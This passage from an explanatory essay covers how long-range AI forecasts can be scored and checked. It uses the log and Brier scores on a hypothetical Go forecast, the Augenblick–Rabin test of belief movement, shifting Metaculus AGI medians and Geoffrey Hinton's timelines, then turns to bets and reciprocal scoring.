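A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that people expect their best score if they state the probabilities they believe. Many simple rules fail this requirement. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, and her penalty is the gap between her stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Her expected penalty is 0.42 if she says 30% but only 0.30 if she says 0%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score squares the gap, which lowers her expected penalty to 0.21 if she says 30% and leaves it at 0.30 if she says 0%.

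The logarithmic score is also proper, and it is more convenient for arrival dates. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If her hazard for a year is h, she scores ln(1 − h) if the technology does not arrive and ln h if it does. Her yearly scores add up to the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole record, so a reader can compare two forecasters by dividing one probability by the other.

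As an example, suppose two people, Ruth and Tom, had forecast in July 1997 when a computer program would beat a top Go player. Ruth gave it a 5% chance of happening within a century, and Tom gave it a 50% chance of happening within 20 years. Both assumed that the chance would be the same each year as long as it hadn't happened yet. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in the nineteenth year.

| Probability given in 1997 | Ruth | Tom |
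|---|---|---|
| Arrival in a given year, if not before | 0.051% | 3.4% |
| No arrival in the first 18 years | 99% | 54% |
| Arrival within 19 years | 1.0% | 48% |
| Arrival in year 19 exactly | 0.051% | 1.8% |

Arrival within 19 years favours Tom's forecast over Ruth's by about 50 to 1. A reader who trusted Ruth's forecast ten times as much as Tom's in 1997 should therefore have trusted Tom's five times as much as Ruth's by 2016. Scoring each year separately gives a smaller ratio, 36 to 1, because Tom had put nearly half of his probability on the 18 years in which no program succeeded.

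A steady hazard gives early arrival a higher probability than a confident claim suggests. If Ruth had instead used the bell curve from the first section, centred on year 150, she would have given arrival within 19 years less than 1 chance in 100,000. If the technology did arrive in that time, this extra confidence would barely increase her Brier penalty, since a 1% forecast would already incur 0.98 out of a possible 1. The logarithmic penalty has no maximum, so it would keep rising as the probability she gave to arrival fell.

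Ruth stands for a confident forecaster, not for Piet Hut. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quotes his remark about a hundred years, which was hedged and gave no probabilities. If he meant a median of 100 years, with the same chance of arrival each year given that it hadn't yet arrived, he gave arrival within 19 years a 12% chance, and the outcome favours Tom's forecast over his by only 4 to 1. Go is also a famous case because the program came early, so the example shows how to score a claim, not how accurate such claims usually are.

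### How little a quiet year shows

Each year that no program beat a top player moved the score only about 3.5% in Ruth's favour. After nine years she was ahead by 1.4 to 1. If the whole century had passed without a winning program, she would have been ahead by 30 to 1, which is less than Tom gained from one match.

The next table compares Ruth's hazard with those of three rivals who also assume a steady hazard. The last rival's date is roughly the median date AI researchers gave in 2023 for the automation of every occupation.

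| Rival's median wait | Ruth's lead after 1 quiet year | After 10 quiet years | Quiet years until Ruth leads by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 17 |
| 20 years | 1.03 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 67 |
| 93 years | 1.007 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 | More than 100 |

A few decades without human-level AI are enough to discredit someone who expects it within five years, but a decade without it would give almost no evidence about whether a confident sceptic or the typical researcher of 2023 is right. Even a century without it would favour the sceptic by only 2 to 1.

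Yearly scoring cannot test the upper limit of a 100-to-200-year forecast in time to be useful. Someone who expects a technology in 100 to 200 years and someone who expects it in 1,000 years can assign the same tiny probability of arrival to each year of the coming century. If they do, their scores will be identical until about 2126.

### What changes of mind reveal

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next change to her forecast. If she expects to give an event 60% next year, she already has a reason to give it 60% today. Repeated changes in one direction therefore suggest that she is reacting too slowly to the evidence or started from a bad model. A short run is weak evidence of either, because if changes up and down are equally likely, five in a row will all go the same way one time in sixteen.

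A forecast's rises and falls need not be equally likely, however, as long as the less likely move is proportionately larger. In 1997 Tom gave a 50% chance to a winning program by July 2017. A year later, with no such program, he should have lowered this to 48.2%. The 97% chance of that small fall balanced the 3% chance of a jump to 100%. So a good forecaster who is waiting for a sudden event will usually make many small changes in the same direction.

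Median dates are harder to use in this test than probabilities for a fixed year. If a technology that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving each year, and there is no other news, the median date gets a year later every year. Somebody who has said "twenty years away" for decades may therefore be consistent. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves more generally that if a forecaster reports only her average expectation, any series of changes could be reasonable, because an observer can't tell how wide her range of possible values was.

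Probabilities range from 0 to 1, which limits how far they should move. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and uses evidence well, the chance that she will ever raise her estimate to 50% is at most 10%. Otherwise the event, which happens half the time once she reaches 50%, would happen more than 5% of the time overall. If far more than a tenth of the people who gave a technology 5% for the coming century later give it 50%, they were probably overconfident as a group. But they read the same news, so one surprise could have moved them all, and their revisions shouldn't be counted as independent errors.

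Augenblick and Rabin turn this limit into a test that works before anyone knows the right answer. They measure a forecaster's movement by adding up the squares of her changes in probability, and her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. If she updates correctly, her total movement equals, on average, the reduction in her uncertainty. A forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty should therefore move by 0.25 on average. A forecast that goes from 50% to 80%, 30%, 70% and then 100% moves by 0.59. That much movement could be bad luck on one question, but not on every question.

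The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair nearly passed the test once the researchers removed very rapid changes.

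People may make such errors partly because they misjudge how much a piece of evidence should change their forecasts. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster who underreacts would revise her forecast several times in the same direction as she gradually catches up, while one who overreacts would later reverse her revisions.

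The test needs more data than one long-range forecast can supply. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about a dozen questions that each start at 50% and are tracked until they are resolved. The test also can't identify a stubborn forecaster from a single series of tiny changes. Someone who repeats "2200" every year will never fail it, whether they are using good judgement or ignoring the evidence.

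### Metaculus and Geoffrey Hinton

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The first is when a developer will announce a "weakly general" AI system, and the second is the same question for a "general" system, which has to meet harder criteria. The table gives the median date for each.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – |
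| By early 2024 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the January 2026 date and the shift of about 25 years that brought the forecast forward to it. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows the February 2025 dates, and the newest dates come from Metaculus' list of questions.

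The forecast dates moved much earlier up to 2024, but in 2025 and 2026 they moved in both directions. The median date for weakly general AI moved ten months later and then a year earlier. In February 2025, forecasters gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 21 October 2027, and twenty months later they put the chance of arrival by that date only slightly above 50%. Over the same period, the range containing the middle half of the probability shrank from over six years to about three. Anyone who expected the early 2020s trend toward earlier dates to continue would have been wrong about the next year and a half.

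The earlier fall looks more like a mistake, but the medians alone can't establish that. If forecasters in 2020 had given arrival by January 2026 a 10% chance and then updated well, the chance of their forecast ever reaching 50% was at most one in five. Starting from 25%, it was at most one in two. The question was still open in October 2026, so the technology had not arrived by the January 2026 median, but that should happen with half of all medians. Different people may also have answered in different years, since about 1,500 had taken part by February 2025 and 1,800 by late 2026.

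Such a question may not be settled quickly even after the technology arrives. Under the rules of Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide disputed cases by majority vote. The date that counts is the day the system first became publicly known, which may be earlier than the vote.

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind more abruptly. He long expected AI to surpass people in 30 to 50 years, but after he left Google in 2023 he spoke of 5 to 20 years, according to the Chinese profile *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026). PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* describes his April 2025 estimate of 4 to 19 years as a significant acceleration. In November 2026 he said 3 to 10 years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

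| Year | Wait he gave | Years this covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| 2025 | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |
| 2026 | 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

In calendar years, Hinton's supposed acceleration of 2025 moved his forecast one year later. The early end of his range has hardly changed since 2023, while the late end moved eight years earlier in 2026. He has therefore made one very large revision and one moderate one, and two revisions are too few to show that he habitually updates too slowly.

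The large revision is still informative if he meant his earlier range seriously. If he was 95% sure that the wait was at least 30 years, and he used evidence well, there was at most about a one in nineteen chance that he would later become 95% sure it was less than 20. But he attached no probabilities to either range, and "30 to 50 years" may have meant only that he wasn't worried yet. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he now says superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. His forecast about radiologists erred in the other direction, so he has no consistent bias that a listener could correct for.

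In September 2026 Hinton told members of the US Congress that predictions had fallen from 30–50 years to 10 or 20, and then to only a few, according to Taralej's *Нобелов лауреат предупреди*. Someone who expects predictions to keep falling would, to be consistent, adopt the earlier date now. The Metaculus record is a reason not to assume that they will keep falling.

### Milestones and bets

People who disagree about 2150 can test their views sooner if they agree in advance on an earlier event to which they give different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to do half of today's office jobs by 2035, and an enthusiast gives it 70%. The result would favour the enthusiast by 7 to 1 if this happens, and the sceptic by 3 to 1 if it doesn't. Even an impressive event would not help show which of them is right if both had given it a 60% chance.

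Forecasters who disagree about a distant date also need to write down how each early result would change their forecasts for it. Otherwise, a sceptic whose forecast about office jobs proves wrong can reply that those jobs were never the difficult part. The early results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, for instance, did little to settle its participants' disagreement about 2100.

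Forecasts by sceptics like Brooks are harder to test. If human-level AI requires a fundamentally different technology from today's AI, he can expect years of excellent progress with existing methods. Milestones for those methods cannot test his view unless he also says what early progress on the different technology would look like. Developers can also train their systems for a milestone once it is known to matter, and then reach it without the wider ability it was supposed to indicate.

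A public bet makes the terms precise and gives both sides a reason to be careful. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, by 2029. Each put up $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. They had to write detailed rules about the judges and the length of the interviews, which few people do when they announce a date. But a bet at equal stakes shows only that Kapor thought the chance of a computer passing was below 50% and Kurzweil thought it was above, so it would not distinguish a sceptic at 45% from one at 1%.

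Bets at longer odds reveal more about a forecaster's confidence but are expensive to hold for decades. Someone who is 95% sure that human-level AI won't arrive within 30 years should be willing to risk $1,900 to win $100. If that money could otherwise earn 5% a year, she would lose about $6,300 in interest over the 30 years. Investing the stakes avoids most of this loss. But nobody can collect on a bet about 2150, and at the same rate, $100 payable in a century is worth about 76 cents today. Bets can therefore test only the first few decades of a very long forecast.

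### Forecasting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* grades a forecast against another group's answer instead of the unknown outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each person wins more money the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* presents the method as an alternative to waiting a century. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to do the same.

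Forecasters rewarded for matching each other can also agree on answers that took little work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all lazily say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Each choice is stable because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same answer, only the 500 million forecast remains stable.

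Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions with real answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast COVID-19 figures, the weather, share prices and oil prices for the end of the month. A random third could win money for accuracy, another third for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest through a lottery that ignored their answers. The table shows the median error relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

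| What earned the prize | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked as well as rewarding accuracy for central forecasts, and slightly worse for whole distributions. Both methods did better than the lottery. But the questions looked less than four weeks ahead, and the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the people trying to match them also had a reason to be accurate. Neither group would have that incentive for a forecast about 2150, because prizes could not be based on an outcome that is still unknown.

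A second experiment came closer to those conditions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies. The teams had no contact with each other, yet they ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined forecasts of the number of deaths were much too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the actual number was nearly three times that by the end of September. Two separate teams can agree closely because they have read the same reports and made the same mistake.

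The method also gives forecasters a reason to hide an unusual opinion. Seven of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams reduce this problem when the opinion rests on a fact that few people know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument doesn't cover an unpopular theory about AI, which everyone on the other team may know and reject.

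Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for an AI gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad shows how this could go wrong, because someone who privately thought the chance was 50% would have scored better by answering 2%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock defend the method for long-range questions but acknowledge that its benefits may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.
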